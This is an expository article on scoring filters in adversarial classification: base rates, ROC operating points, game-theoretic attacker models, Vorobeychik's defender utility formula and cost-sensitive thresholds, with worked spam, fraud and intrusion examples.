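# Defender utility in adversarial classification: weighing accepted benign traffic against losses from undetected attacks

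## What a filter decides, and why accuracy is a poor measure of it

Adversarial classification is the task of separating harmful inputs from harmless ones when the senders of the harmful ones try to avoid detection. Spam filters, fraud checks on card payments, intrusion detection systems (programs that monitor a network or computer for break-ins) and the screens AI companies place in front of their language models all do this. One way to score such a filter is defender utility, which is the expected value of the benign traffic it lets through minus the expected loss from the attacks it misses.

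When a message arrives at a mid-sized company, the mail filter reduces it to a list of features, x, such as the words in it, the sender's domain, and whether it carries a link or an attachment. A classifier, a program trained on labeled past messages, uses x to estimate the probability p(x) that the message comes from an attacker. A second step then accepts or blocks the message, where blocking includes quarantining it or sending it to an analyst.

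Many filters combine the two steps by blocking everything whose score exceeds a threshold. Vorobeychik (2013), in *Cyber Games*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, argued for separating them. The learning step estimates p(x) from the attacks seen so far, and a separate calculation chooses q(x), the probability that the filter blocks an input with features x. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) also separates them. One reason to do so is that the decision must respect limits unrelated to probabilities. For example, a company with three analysts cannot inspect 10,000 messages a day, however suspicious they look. Another reason is that q(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the filter may block a given kind of message only some of the time.

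### Four outcomes and the base rate

Every message is either an attack or benign, and the filter either blocks it or accepts it. Blocking a benign message is an error called a false positive, and accepting an attack is an error called a false negative. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of benign messages that it blocks. The base rate is the share of all messages that are attacks.

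Suppose the company receives 100,000 messages in a week and 100 of them are attacks, a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The filter has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it blocks 99 attacks and misses one. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 benign messages and delivers the other 98,901. Accuracy, the share of inputs that the filter handles correctly, is (99 + 98,901) / 100,000, or 99%. Yet only 99 of the 1,098 blocked messages, about 9%, are attacks. If the company switched the filter off, all 100 attacks would be delivered, but accuracy would rise to 99.9% because all 99,900 benign messages would be delivered too.

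Bayes' theorem gives the 9% directly. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate:

share of blocked inputs that are attacks = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

When b is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. Perfect detection would raise the share in the example only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. People who judge such cases by intuition tend to ignore b, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only about 2% of its alarms are real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and the rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds are real.

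Axelsson worried that security officers would learn to ignore alarms if too many were false. He assumed that an officer could tolerate half of them being false, and thought even that was generous. His evidence came from studies in places like power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments with security staff. An automatic mail filter has no officer checking its alarms, so its false positives do harm by keeping people from reading legitimate mail, such as invoices.

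Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, similarly argued that excellent test results can mislead. A detector that catches every attack and has a 1% false alarm rate can still overwhelm its operators with false alarms. They proposed plotting the detection rate against the share of alarms that are false, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate, since the true base rate is uncertain.

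That is a better picture than accuracy, but a filter can still be worthwhile when few of the messages it blocks are attacks. The filter in the example blocks about ten benign messages for each attack it stops. This is an excellent trade if the attacks are fake invoices that cost the company 40,000 euros apiece and the benign messages are newsletters, but a terrible one if the attacks are advertisements for pills and the benign messages are customers' orders. Accuracy is the same in both cases because it counts all errors equally. A filter can beat "accept everything" on accuracy only if it blocks more attacks than benign messages, a standard that treats a lost newsletter and a successful fraud as equally bad. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in intrusion detection, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring the alarms makes the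 detector useless. To choose between those extremes, the defender needs values for both kinds of error, which the utility function supplies.

### The ROC curve and the operating point

The company can choose the threshold that p(x) must reach before the filter blocks a message. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more benign mail. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Each threshold corresponds to a point on the curve, called an operating point. The table shows three invented operating points for the company's filter, with the same 100,000 messages and 100 attacks. The counts are averages.

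| Setting | False positive rate | Detection rate | Attacks missed | Benign messages blocked | Accuracy | Attacks as a share of blocked messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 99.90% | – |
| High threshold | 0.1% | 80% | 20 | 100 | 99.88% | 44% |
| Middle threshold | 1% | 99% | 1 | 999 | 99.00% | 9% |
| Low threshold | 5% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 4,995 | 95.00% | 2% |

Accuracy ranks the most permissive setting highest and the strictest lowest. Comparing each setting with the next is more useful. Lowering the threshold from high to middle stops 19 more attacks and blocks 899 more benign messages, about 47 for each attack. Lowering it again blocks more than 4,000 benign messages for each further attack it stops. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on the value of delivering a benign message and of stopping an attack.

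Each axis of the ROC curve is a rate within a single class, so the curve does not change with the base rate. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, called this the curve's most attractive property, because the proportion of spam shifts from month to month and the loss from receiving it differs between users. A defender can measure the curve once and then pick the point that fits the local losses and base rate. Lisý and colleagues also argued that the usual way of picking this point is optimal only if no attacker is trying to avoid detection.

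Their running example is password guessing. An intruder tries passwords against a server, and the defender investigates whenever the rate of login attempts exceeds a limit. With a low limit, she spends her time on users who have forgotten their passwords, while a high one gives the intruder a good chance of getting in. An intruder who knows the limit will guess at a rate just under it, so the detection rate she read off the ROC curve does not apply to him.

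### Attackers who respond to the filter

A static attacker sends the same input whatever the filter does. Vorobeychik had in mind people who reuse ready-made tools and templates. An adaptive attacker knows or learns the filter's policy and picks the input that works best against it. Most defenders face both, and the difference matters because a classifier learns from attacks designed before the filter existed.

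The early evidence came from spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) recounts that simple statistical filters worked well at first. Then spammers began to pad their messages with innocent words and break up the incriminating ones with stray punctuation. Once the filters could recognise those tricks, the spammers found new ones.

Classifiers are usually trained on the assumption that the data they are used on will resemble their training data. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) pointed out in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* that evasion breaks this assumption. Suppose last year's mail included 110 messages with ZIP files, of which 100 were attacks, and 1,000 messages with PDFs, all benign. A classifier trained on that mail gives a ZIP file a p(x) of 0.91 and a PDF a p(x) of 0. A filter that blocks every ZIP file has a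 detection rate of 100% on the old data. If the attackers then switch to PDFs, the detection rate falls to zero, and the filter still blocks ten legitimate ZIP files. The true probability that a PDF is an attack is now 100 in 1,100, or 9%, but the classifier still estimates it as 0.

The new mail contains no attacks with ZIP files, so a filter retrained on it would let ZIP files through again, and the attackers would go back to using them. Methods for data that drift over time have the same weakness. Dalvi and colleagues noted that these methods allow the source of the data to change, but do not allow the change to depend on the classifier. The old data are still useful because they show that the attackers chose ZIP files when nothing blocked them. Vorobeychik treats such a choice as evidence of the form of attack that attackers prefer.

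An attacker can learn the policy by watching what gets through. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a fixed classifier of some type, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently learn a close copy. The attacker labels each input with the observed decision and runs the defender's own learning method on the result. The defender's classifier fits those labels perfectly and belongs to the family that the method searches, so with enough data the method finds a classifier arbitrarily close to it. Their experiments with two common types of spam classifier, trained on Enron email, broadly agreed with the theory, and the more effective of the two learning methods was also better for copying. The theorem assumes a large supply of observed decisions, which an attacker on a closely watched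 system may not have.

### Mixed strategies and equilibrium

If each side's best move depends on the other's, the defender cannot choose a policy from past data alone. In game theory, a pure strategy is a single action, and a mixed strategy chooses at random among several actions, each with a set probability. A filter with q(x) = 0.8 uses a mixed strategy on messages with features x.

Suppose an attacker can send the company a malicious attachment or stay away, and the defender can inspect a message with an attachment or accept it. She loses 1 whenever she inspects, and inspection always finds the attack. If an attack gets through, she loses 10 and the attacker gains 4. If she catches it, he loses 1. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff.

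| | Attacker sends an attack | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Defender inspects | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Defender accepts | −10, 4 | 0, 0 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable. If the defender always inspects, the attacker stays away, and she would then do better not to inspect. If she stops inspecting, he attacks again. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone, and in this game it is mixed. The defender inspects 80% of the time, so an attack is worth 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0 to the attacker, the same as staying away. The attacker attacks 10% of the time, so the defender's expected loss is 1 whether she accepts (0.1 × 10) or inspects.

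Now suppose the defender moves first. She commits to inspecting slightly more than 80% of the time, and the attacker learns this before he acts. An attack now has a negative expected payoff, so he stays away, and her only loss is from the inspections, about 0.8. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome when the defender commits to a policy and the attacker responds to it. She inspects about as often as in the Nash equilibrium but loses less, because her commitment deters the attacks. The commitment has to be binding, because once the attacker stays away, she would lose less by dropping the inspections, and if he expected her to do that, he would attack. Committing to inspect every message would also keep him away, but she would lose 1.

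The order of moves doesn't affect the payoffs in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is exactly the other's gain. Cárdenas and Baras worked out such a game, in which the attacker controls only the base rate of attacks. The detector catches 75% of attacks and raises a false alarm on half of all benign events, and the operator wants to minimize errors. Her best plan is to investigate alarms with probability 4/5 and ignore them with probability 1/5. She is then wrong 2/5 of the time, whatever base rate the attacker picks. Mail filtering is seldom zero-sum, since a spammer gains nothing when the filter blocks a legitimate newsletter.

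Dalvi and colleagues doubted that Nash equilibrium could guide a real filter, because it assumes the opponent plays optimally and is generally intractable to compute. The Stackelberg model also assumes an attacker who responds optimally, but its order of moves fits a filter well because the policy is already running when the attacker chooses his message, and he can send trial messages to his own account. Vorobeychik adopted that order. He assumed that the attacker has full knowledge of q(x), and left attackers who are still learning the policy to future work.

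## The defender's utility function, term by term

To compare filtering policies, the defender needs a single score for each one that takes account of how attackers respond. Vorobeychik proposed this one in his 2013 slides:

U = Σ over x of [ (1 − q(x)) · G(x) · (1 − p(x)) − p(x) · (P_S · v_S(x;q) + P_A · v_A(x;q)) ]

The defender's utility is the expected value of the benign inputs that the filter accepts, minus the expected loss from attacks.

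| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| q(x) | Probability that the filter blocks an input with features x | None (0 to 1) |
| p(x) | Estimated probability that the input comes from an attacker | None (0 to 1) |
| G(x) | What the defender gains by accepting a benign input x | Euros |
| V(x) | What she loses when an attack whose preferred form is x gets through at full effect | Euros |
| P_S, P_A | Shares of attackers who are static and adaptive, adding up to 1 | None (0 to 1) |
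| v_S(x;q) | Expected loss from a static attacker, V(x) · (1 − q(x)) | Euros |
| v_A(x;q) | Expected loss from an adaptive attacker after he has responded to the policy | Euros |

The defender chooses q, and everything else is either an input or follows from q. Suppose all attackers are static and a message has a 2% chance of being an attack. Delivering it is worth 2 euros if it is benign and costs 500 euros if it is an attack. The expected value of accepting it is 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 500, or about −8 euros, while blocking it is worth 0. The defender should therefore block the message, even though it has a 98% chance of being benign. If an attack cost only 50 euros, accepting the message would be worth about 1 euro.

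G(x) is the difference in value to the defender between accepting a benign message and blocking it. Vorobeychik uses q(x) for blocking, inspecting or raising an alert, so the size of G depends on which of these the filter does. If the filter holds a harmless invoice for inspection and an analyst releases it an hour later, G is only the value of having the invoice an hour sooner.

In the slides, V(x) is both the defender's loss and the attacker's gain. These can differ a lot in practice. A ransomware gang might collect 50,000 euros from a company that loses 500,000. The difference doesn't affect which disguise the attacker picks, because V(x) multiplies the value of every disguise by the same number. The defender can therefore use her own loss in the formula, provided that a disguise that halves the attacker's gain also halves her loss.

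The earlier example, where 100 of 110 ZIP files were attacks and all 1,000 PDFs were benign, can show the loss from adaptive attackers. Suppose each benign message is worth 1 euro, an attack with a ZIP file costs 40 euros, and half the attackers are adaptive. A filter that blocks every ZIP file stops the static half. The others switch to PDFs, which fool fewer people, so each attack then costs 30 euros on average. The filter's utility is 1,000 − 100 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 30), or −500 euros. If all the attackers were static, it would be 1,000 euros.

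These attacks arrive as PDFs, but the model counts the losses they cause in the terms for ZIP files, because p(x) describes the form that attackers preferred before they responded to the filter. An estimate of 0 for PDFs is therefore correct in this model, although it would be a badly wrong forecast of next month's mail.

The model also makes two simplifications. The first is that P_A is the same for every x, although one would expect more adaptive attackers behind invoice fraud than behind pill advertisements. The second is that p(x) is fixed, so a strict filter can weaken attacks but can't make anyone stop attacking, whereas the defender in the inspection game above did.

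### Why the sum runs over a sample

In principle, x ranges over every possible combination of features. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. Vorobeychik assumed a finite set and suggested using either a sample of inputs or a batch awaiting a decision.

Summing over a sample of real mail also weights each kind of message by how often people receive it. The formula has no factor for how common x is, so a sum over all possible messages would count one that nobody sends as heavily as a popular newsletter. With a sample, U is the total utility of filtering those messages, and dividing by the number of messages gives the average per message.

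A policy computed for a sample of messages doesn't specify what to do with a message outside it. The model also limits the attacker to the sampled inputs, whereas a real attacker can write something new. Vorobeychik himself called the assumption problematic and proposed approximating q(x) with a function that covers all inputs.

He handled limited staff with a separate constraint, which caps the sum of q(x) at a fraction c of the number of inputs. If c is 0.02, the company can inspect at most 2,000 of its 100,000 messages, and U includes no charge for those inspections. That is reasonable for a fixed team of analysts, but a company that pays for each inspection would do better to subtract the price from U.

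### Separating prediction from decision

The decision step chooses the q(x) that maximizes U, and it treats the learning step as a black box that supplies p(x). Vorobeychik's example was naive Bayes, which counts how often each word occurs in attacks and in benign messages and treats the words as independent evidence. If the company decides that customers' orders are worth more than it thought, it can change G and recompute the policy without retraining the classifier, and it can also replace the classifier without reconsidering the values.

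This arrangement requires accurate probabilities from the classifier, not just a correct ranking. If a classifier ranks messages correctly but reports 0.9 where the true probability is 0.6, an operator tuning the threshold by hand can compensate by raising it, but the optimization uses 0.9 as the true probability. Naive Bayes is prone to this overconfidence because it counts words like "invoice" and "payment" as independent evidence even though they tend to occur together.

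The slides list John Ross Wallrabenstein of Purdue University as a collaborator, and he and Vorobeychik published a workshop paper on the approach in 2014. Li and Vorobeychik developed it further in *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, where they used learning to infer what attackers prefer. They argued that existing work on robust classifiers neglected operational limits and randomization. Their optimization problem was too large to solve directly, so they developed ways to approximate it.

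A project at Sandia took the same approach. One of its reports, *Using Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (2016), criticizes ordinary machine learning for producing predictions without showing an operator how to act on them or what losses acting will bring. In another report with the same title, Davis, Dunlavy and colleagues described separating prediction from decision as the project's main conceptual contribution.

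### Counting gains or counting costs

Papers also commonly count the cost of false positives instead of the value of accepted traffic. For example, *Multi-Defender Strategic Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*, by Laszka, Lou and Vorobeychik, describes choosing an email threshold as a tradeoff between the risk from malicious mail that gets through and the cost of blocking benign mail. Both approaches lead to the same best policy.

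To prove this, write L(q) for the expected loss from attacks under policy q. The utility U and the total cost C are:

U(q) = Σ (1 − q(x)) · G(x) · (1 − p(x)) − L(q)

C(q) = Σ q(x) · G(x) · (1 − p(x)) + L(q)

When we add them, L(q) cancels. The filter accepts a benign message with probability 1 − q(x) and blocks it with probability q(x), and these add up to 1. So:

U(q) + C(q) = Σ G(x) · (1 − p(x)) = K

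K is the value of all the benign traffic in the sample and does not depend on q. Since U(q) = K − C(q), the policy with the lowest cost has the highest utility. The proof makes no assumption about L(q), so the result also holds for adaptive attackers. A blocking budget doesn't change the result, because it rules out the same policies whether the defender maximizes U or minimizes C.

Counting gains gives zero a clear meaning. A filter that blocks everything gains nothing and loses nothing, so its utility is 0. If the company knows only that its costs are 30,000 euros a week, it must compare them with K to see whether its email service is worth running. A utility of −30,000 euros means it would do better to close the service.

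If the company can block as much as it likes, the best policy never has negative utility, because blocking everything is always an option and has zero utility. The best available utility can be negative if a budget limits how much the company can block, or if it has only a few thresholds to choose from. The ZIP filter above had a utility of −500 euros, so blocking all mail would have been better.

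Blocking a benign message can do harm beyond the lost value, as when a customer whose order bounces goes to a competitor. If this harm is F(x), accepting the message is better than blocking it by G(x) + F(x), so the defender can find the best policy by using that sum in place of G(x). To decide whether to keep the service open, she can still compare the resulting score with zero if closing it would do the same harm as blocking every benign message. If closing would do no such harm, perhaps because customers know to order by telephone, she first has to subtract F(x) for every benign message.

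### When the 1-in-1,000 filter is worth having

The filter in the first example delivered 98,901 of 99,900 benign messages and missed one of 100 attacks. Suppose that every benign message is worth G, every attack costs V and all attackers are static. Then:

- Accepting everything has a utility of 99,900 G − 100 V.
- Using the filter has a utility of 98,901 G − V.

The filter is better than accepting everything when 99 V is greater than 999 G, or when V exceeds about 10 G. Accepting everything is worse than closing the service once V exceeds 999 G, while the filter remains better than closing until V reaches 98,901 G.

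The same calculation works for the other thresholds in the earlier table. The high threshold is better than no filter once V exceeds 1.25 G. The middle threshold (the filter above) becomes better than the high one at about 47 G, and the low threshold becomes better than the middle one at about 4,440 G. The table below applies these results to the two cases from the first section, with invented values. In one, the attacks are fake invoices that cost 40,000 euros each, and the benign messages are newsletters worth 10 cents each. In the other, the attacks are pill advertisements that cost 1 euro each in wasted time, and the benign messages are orders worth 50 euros each.

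| Setting | Fake invoices among newsletters (thousands of euros a week) | Pill advertisements among orders (thousands of euros a week) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | −3,990 | 4,995 |
| High threshold | −790 | 4,990 |
| Middle threshold | −30 | 4,945 |
| Low threshold | 5 | 4,745 |
| Block everything | 0 | 0 |

The company with the orders should switch the filter off. The company with the newsletters needs the low threshold, since it would lose 30,000 euros a week with a filter that catches 99% of the frauds. Its gain of 5,000 euros a week at the low threshold depends on a detection rate of 99.9%. At 99.7%, it would lose about 2,500 euros a week, and with only 100 attacks a week, it would take months to tell those two rates apart.

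### A utility table and the price of measuring

Dalvi and colleagues gave the defender a separate utility for each of the four outcomes. In their spam experiments, she gained 1 for each email she classified correctly and lost 1 for each spam message she accepted. She lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate email, depending on the experiment.

The best policy depends on only two differences in this table. With the penalty of 10, accepting an email instead of blocking it raises her score by 11 if the email is legitimate and lowers it by 2 if it is spam. The table therefore leads to the same decisions as G = 11 and V = 2. She should block an email if the odds that it is spam exceed 11 to 2, a probability of about 85%. With the penalty of 1,000, the probability must exceed 99.8%.

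Here, however, a policy can score below zero and still be better than blocking everything. One of their two datasets had 642 legitimate emails and 789 spam messages. Accepting everything scores (642 − 789) / 1,431, or about −0.1 per email. Blocking everything scores far worse, about −3.9 with the penalty of 10. If we set the score for blocking everything to zero, as in Vorobeychik's formula, accepting everything scores about 3.8.

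The other dataset came from a linguistics mailing list and had 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages. In one experiment, the simulated spammer could add words to his messages. Each added word lowered his utility by 1 and getting past the filter raised it by 20, so he would add up to 20 words. The table shows the results for the penalty of 10, with average utilities calculated from the reported errors.

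| Filter | Spam missed | Legitimate emails blocked | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 481 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Naive Bayes, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Naive Bayes, altered spam | 481 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Classifier that anticipates the changes, altered spam | 93 | 0 | 0.94 |

Naive Bayes did slightly worse than no filter against altered spam. When the penalty for blocking a legitimate email was 1,000, it did worse than no filter even against unaltered spam, because the one legitimate email it blocked outweighed the 316 spam messages it caught. The classifier that anticipated the changes did well, but under favorable conditions, since it was given the spammer's exact costs and the spammer chose words to defeat naive Bayes.

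Dalvi and colleagues also included the cost of measuring features. Writing m_i for the cost of measuring feature i, their objective is:

U = Σ over (x, y) of P(x, y) · [ u(C(A(x)), y) − Σ over measured features i of m_i ]

Here y is the email's true class, A(x) is the email after any changes the attacker makes, C is the classifier's decision, and u is the entry in the utility table. P(x, y) is how often that kind of email occurs, and it gives common emails more weight in the objective without relying on sampling.

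The defender should measure a feature only if the expected utility it adds exceeds the utility she loses by measuring it. Reading the sender's domain takes almost no resources, but opening an attachment on an isolated machine takes computing time and delays the message. A feature's value depends on which others she measures, so finding the best set could mean checking exponentially many combinations. Dalvi and colleagues added features one at a time, choosing the most useful each time. Their experiments didn't test this part of the model because measuring features takes almost no resources in spam filtering. They thought it would matter more in counter-terrorism, where screening can require many staff and expensive equipment, and can intrude on the privacy of millions of people.

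### Losses that build up over time

All these objectives treat each message as a separate event. But an intruder does damage for as long as they stay in a network, and removing them may interrupt service. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) presents a platform that trains automated defenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its strategy through repeated trials and rewards. The defenders train in simulation, and Hammar then tested their strategies on a virtual copy of the target system, though not on a live one.

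One of the test problems is a network divided into zones. Groups of servers provide services to clients, and the defender can move a server to another zone, change who has access to it or shut it down. Her objective is:

J = Σ over time steps t of γ^(t−1) · Σ over servers i of [ η · u(i,t) − c(i,t) ]

The workflow utility, u(i,t), is the value of the service that server i provides at time t. The intrusion cost, c(i,t), is the cost of any action the defender takes on the server, plus 1 if the attacker controls it. The weight η sets how much service counts relative to intrusion, much as the ratio of G to V does for a mail filter.

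The discount factor γ makes later events count for less. Hammar set it to 0.99, so an event 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as one now. At a loss of 1 per step, a server that stays compromised forever produces a total discounted loss of 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100. If the defender recovers it after ten steps, the loss is about 9.6, plus the penalty for recovering it. To represent this difference in Vorobeychik's formula, the defender would have to estimate in advance how long an intrusion will last and include the total damage in V(x).

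Hammar modeled this problem as a zero-sum game, so the attacker also benefits when the defender interrupts her own service. This assumption fits an attacker who wants to disrupt the service better than one who wants to send spam.

In another problem, the defender watches traffic at a gateway and can take a limited number of defensive actions, the last of which ends the simulation. When the attacker's strategy is fixed, Hammar rewards the defender for every step in which she keeps the service running. The version with an adaptive attacker counts losses instead, so it gives her nothing for a quiet step and penalizes her for acting when there is no intrusion.

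The equivalence proof may not apply here, because it requires K to be the same under every policy. That holds for a mail filter if its decisions don't affect how much benign mail arrives, but here the defender's last action also ends all later service. In the version that counts gains, she then loses the reward for every later step, while in the version that counts losses, a false alarm adds only the charge. She may therefore end the service too readily in the second version unless the charge is large enough to cover what her clients lose afterwards.

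## The best policy when attackers do not adapt

Static attackers don't react to the filter, so the defender can work out the best policy one input at a time. Without adaptive attackers, the utility function becomes:

U = Σ over x of (1 − q(x)) · [ (1 − p(x)) · G(x) − p(x) · V(x) ]

The part in square brackets is the expected value of accepting x. It does not contain q, so the decision about one input has no effect on the value of accepting another. The defender should accept x if the bracket is positive and block it if the bracket is negative. It is negative when p(x) · V(x) is greater than (1 − p(x)) · G(x), and collecting the terms in p(x) gives the cut-off:

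Block x when p(x) > G(x) / (G(x) + V(x))

Suppose there are three messages, a, b and c, with G = 1 and V = 2 for each. The cut-off is 1/3.

| Message | p | Expected value of accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4 | Block |
| b | 0.4 | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 | Block |
| c | 0.05 | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85 | Accept |

This policy has a utility of 0.85, compared with −0.75 for accepting all three messages and 0 for blocking them all. Message b is probably benign, but the defender should block it because accepting an attack loses twice as much utility as accepting a benign message gains.

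Random blocking doesn't help here, because utility is linear in q(x) and so is highest when the defender always blocks x or always accepts it. If she blocked b half the time, her utility would be 0.75, halfway between the results of always blocking it and always accepting it. If p(x) is exactly at the cut-off, every q(x) gives the same utility. The calculation changes when attackers adapt, because someone who would have sent a can send c instead.

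The cut-off depends only on the ratio of V to G. The table includes the two companies from the earlier examples.

| Case | V/G | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Pill advertisements among customers' orders | 0.02 | 98% |
| Both errors equally bad | 1 | 50% |
| Messages a, b and c | 2 | 33% |
| A 500-euro attack against a 2-euro message | 250 | 0.4% |
| Fake invoices among newsletters | 400,000 | 0.00025% |

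A cut-off of 50% maximizes accuracy. When V is much larger than G, the cut-off that maximizes the defender's utility is roughly G/V, so doubling V, the loss from an undetected attack, roughly halves that cut-off.

### Different cut-offs for different inputs

Vorobeychik stated as a proposition that a threshold on p(x) is optimal when all attackers are static and there is no budget constraint. A single threshold is enough if V/G is the same for every input, but otherwise each input needs its own.

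*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example from credit cards. Approving a legitimate purchase earns the bank 2% of its price, and refusing it costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs the full price, while refusing it is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest. For a purchase of x dollars, G is therefore 20 + 0.02x and V is 20 + x. The cut-off is 40% for a $10 purchase, 15% for a $100 purchase and 3.8% for a $1,000 purchase. With a 10% cut-off for every purchase, the bank would wrongly refuse a $10 purchase with a 20% chance of fraud and wrongly approve a $1,000 purchase with an 8% chance.

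Elkan also criticized the costs published with a set of German loan applications, which are 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for accepting a bad one, and 0 for a correct decision. Refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the applicant is, so Elkan argued that the two costs of refusal must be equal. The published costs still give the right cut-off, which is to refuse a loan when the probability that the customer is bad exceeds 1/6, because they differ from a consistent set only by a constant for each type of customer. But they give the wrong difference in total cost between groups with different numbers of good customers. In Elkan's example, one customer for each of the four outcomes leaves the bank 4 worse off, and four good loans leave it 4 better off. The true difference is 8, but the published costs total 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

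### The same rule on the ROC curve

If G and V are the same for all inputs, the defender can apply the rule to a measured ROC curve. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, the average utility per message is:

U = (1 − b) · (1 − f) · G − b · (1 − d) · V

Suppose she lowers the threshold slightly, which raises the detection rate by Δd and the false positive rate by Δf. She gains b · V · Δd from the extra attacks she stops and loses (1 − b) · G · Δf from the extra benign messages she blocks. She should keep lowering the threshold while the gain exceeds the loss. The ratio Δd/Δf is the slope of the ROC curve, which normally falls from left to right, so the best operating point is where:

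slope = (1 − b) · G / (b · V)

This is the cut-off rule in another form. The slope at a given score is how many times more likely an attack is than a benign message to receive that score. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the slope by b / (1 − b) gives the odds that a message with that score is an attack. At the best operating point, these odds equal G/V, so the probability of an attack is G / (G + V).

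Lisý and colleagues described this way of choosing a threshold as routine in fraud detection, digital watermarking and the search for messages hidden in media files. The mail filter from the earlier examples has only three settings, so its curve is made of straight segments. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the defender should move along a segment if its slope exceeds 999 G/V.

| Change of setting | Slope | Worthwhile when V exceeds |
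|---|---|---|
| No filter to high threshold | 800 | 1.25 G |
| High to middle threshold | 21.1 | 47 G |
| Middle to low threshold | 0.225 | 4,440 G |
| Low threshold to blocking everything | 0.00105 | 949,000 G |

A defender may also have several classifiers whose curves cross. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, proposed drawing the convex hull of all the curves, like a string stretched over the top of them. Each classifier whose curve touches the hull can be the best choice for some values and base rates, and any classifier whose curve lies entirely below it is never the best. In one of their examples, benign cases outnumber the others five to one. If both errors are equally bad, the required slope is 5 and one classifier is best. If a missed case is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5 and a different classifier is best.

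Some methods choose an operating point without using G and V, but the choice is optimal only for a particular ratio of the two. For example, maximizing the detection rate minus the false positive rate selects the point where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that point is optimal only if V is 999 times G.

*A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) examines another such measure, intrusion detection capability, which comes from information theory and whose designers wanted to avoid subjective costs. Cárdenas and colleagues applied it to a detector from a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which about 6.5 events in 100,000 were intrusions. The best operating point by this measure had a detection rate of 67% and a false positive rate of 0.028%. They calculated that the costs implicit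 in the measure at that point make a missed intrusion about 59 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who thinks the true ratio is 10 or 1,000 should choose a different point.

### When the base rate is low or uncertain

As the base rate falls, the required slope rises and the best operating point moves toward the lower left corner of the graph, where the filter blocks nothing. The steepest segment of the mail filter's curve has a slope of 800, so if only one message in a million is an attack, even the high threshold is worthwhile only when V exceeds 1,250 G. *A decision analysis method for evaluating computer intrusion detection systems* concludes that a detector's value depends on its costs and the hostility of its environment as well as its ROC curve.

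Low base rates also make an ROC curve hard to read, because the useful part is squeezed against the left edge. Cárdenas and Baras asked whether a false positive rate of 0.1% is much better than one of 0.5%, and argued that people have no intuition for the answer. They called the plot that they proposed instead a Bayesian ROC (B-ROC) curve. Its horizontal axis is the share of alarms that are false:

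B = (1 − b) · f / (b · d + (1 − b) · f)

Cárdenas and Baras drew curves for base rates from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. They presented the method in *B-ROC Curves for the Assessment of Classifiers over Imbalanced Data Sets* (2006). It built on an earlier version in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, which used the share of alarms that were real instead. The table gives B for the mail filter at three base rates.

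| Setting | Detection rate | B at 1 in 100 | B at 1 in 1,000 | B at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 80% | 11% | 56% | 93% |
| Middle threshold | 99% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Low threshold | 99.9% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |

If a company knows only that its base rate is somewhere in this range, anywhere from 11% to 93% of its analysts' alarms could be false at the high threshold.

The filter is better than no filter when B is less than V / (G + V), because a blocked message is an attack with probability 1 − B, which saves V, and benign with probability B, which loses G. If V is 20 G, this limit is 95%, and at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, B is below it at both the high and the middle thresholds. The high threshold is still better than the middle one, which blocks 918 messages that the high threshold accepts. Of these, 98% are benign, so blocking them loses more than it saves. Choosing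 between two thresholds requires the slope between them, because B is an average over all alarms.

A defender who is uncertain about the base rate b can choose the threshold using her average estimate, because utility at a fixed operating point is linear in b. For example, if the base rate is equally likely to be 1 or 19 in 10,000, she should choose the same point as if she knew it was 10 in 10,000. If she can measure the base rate later, she may do better by adjusting the threshold then.

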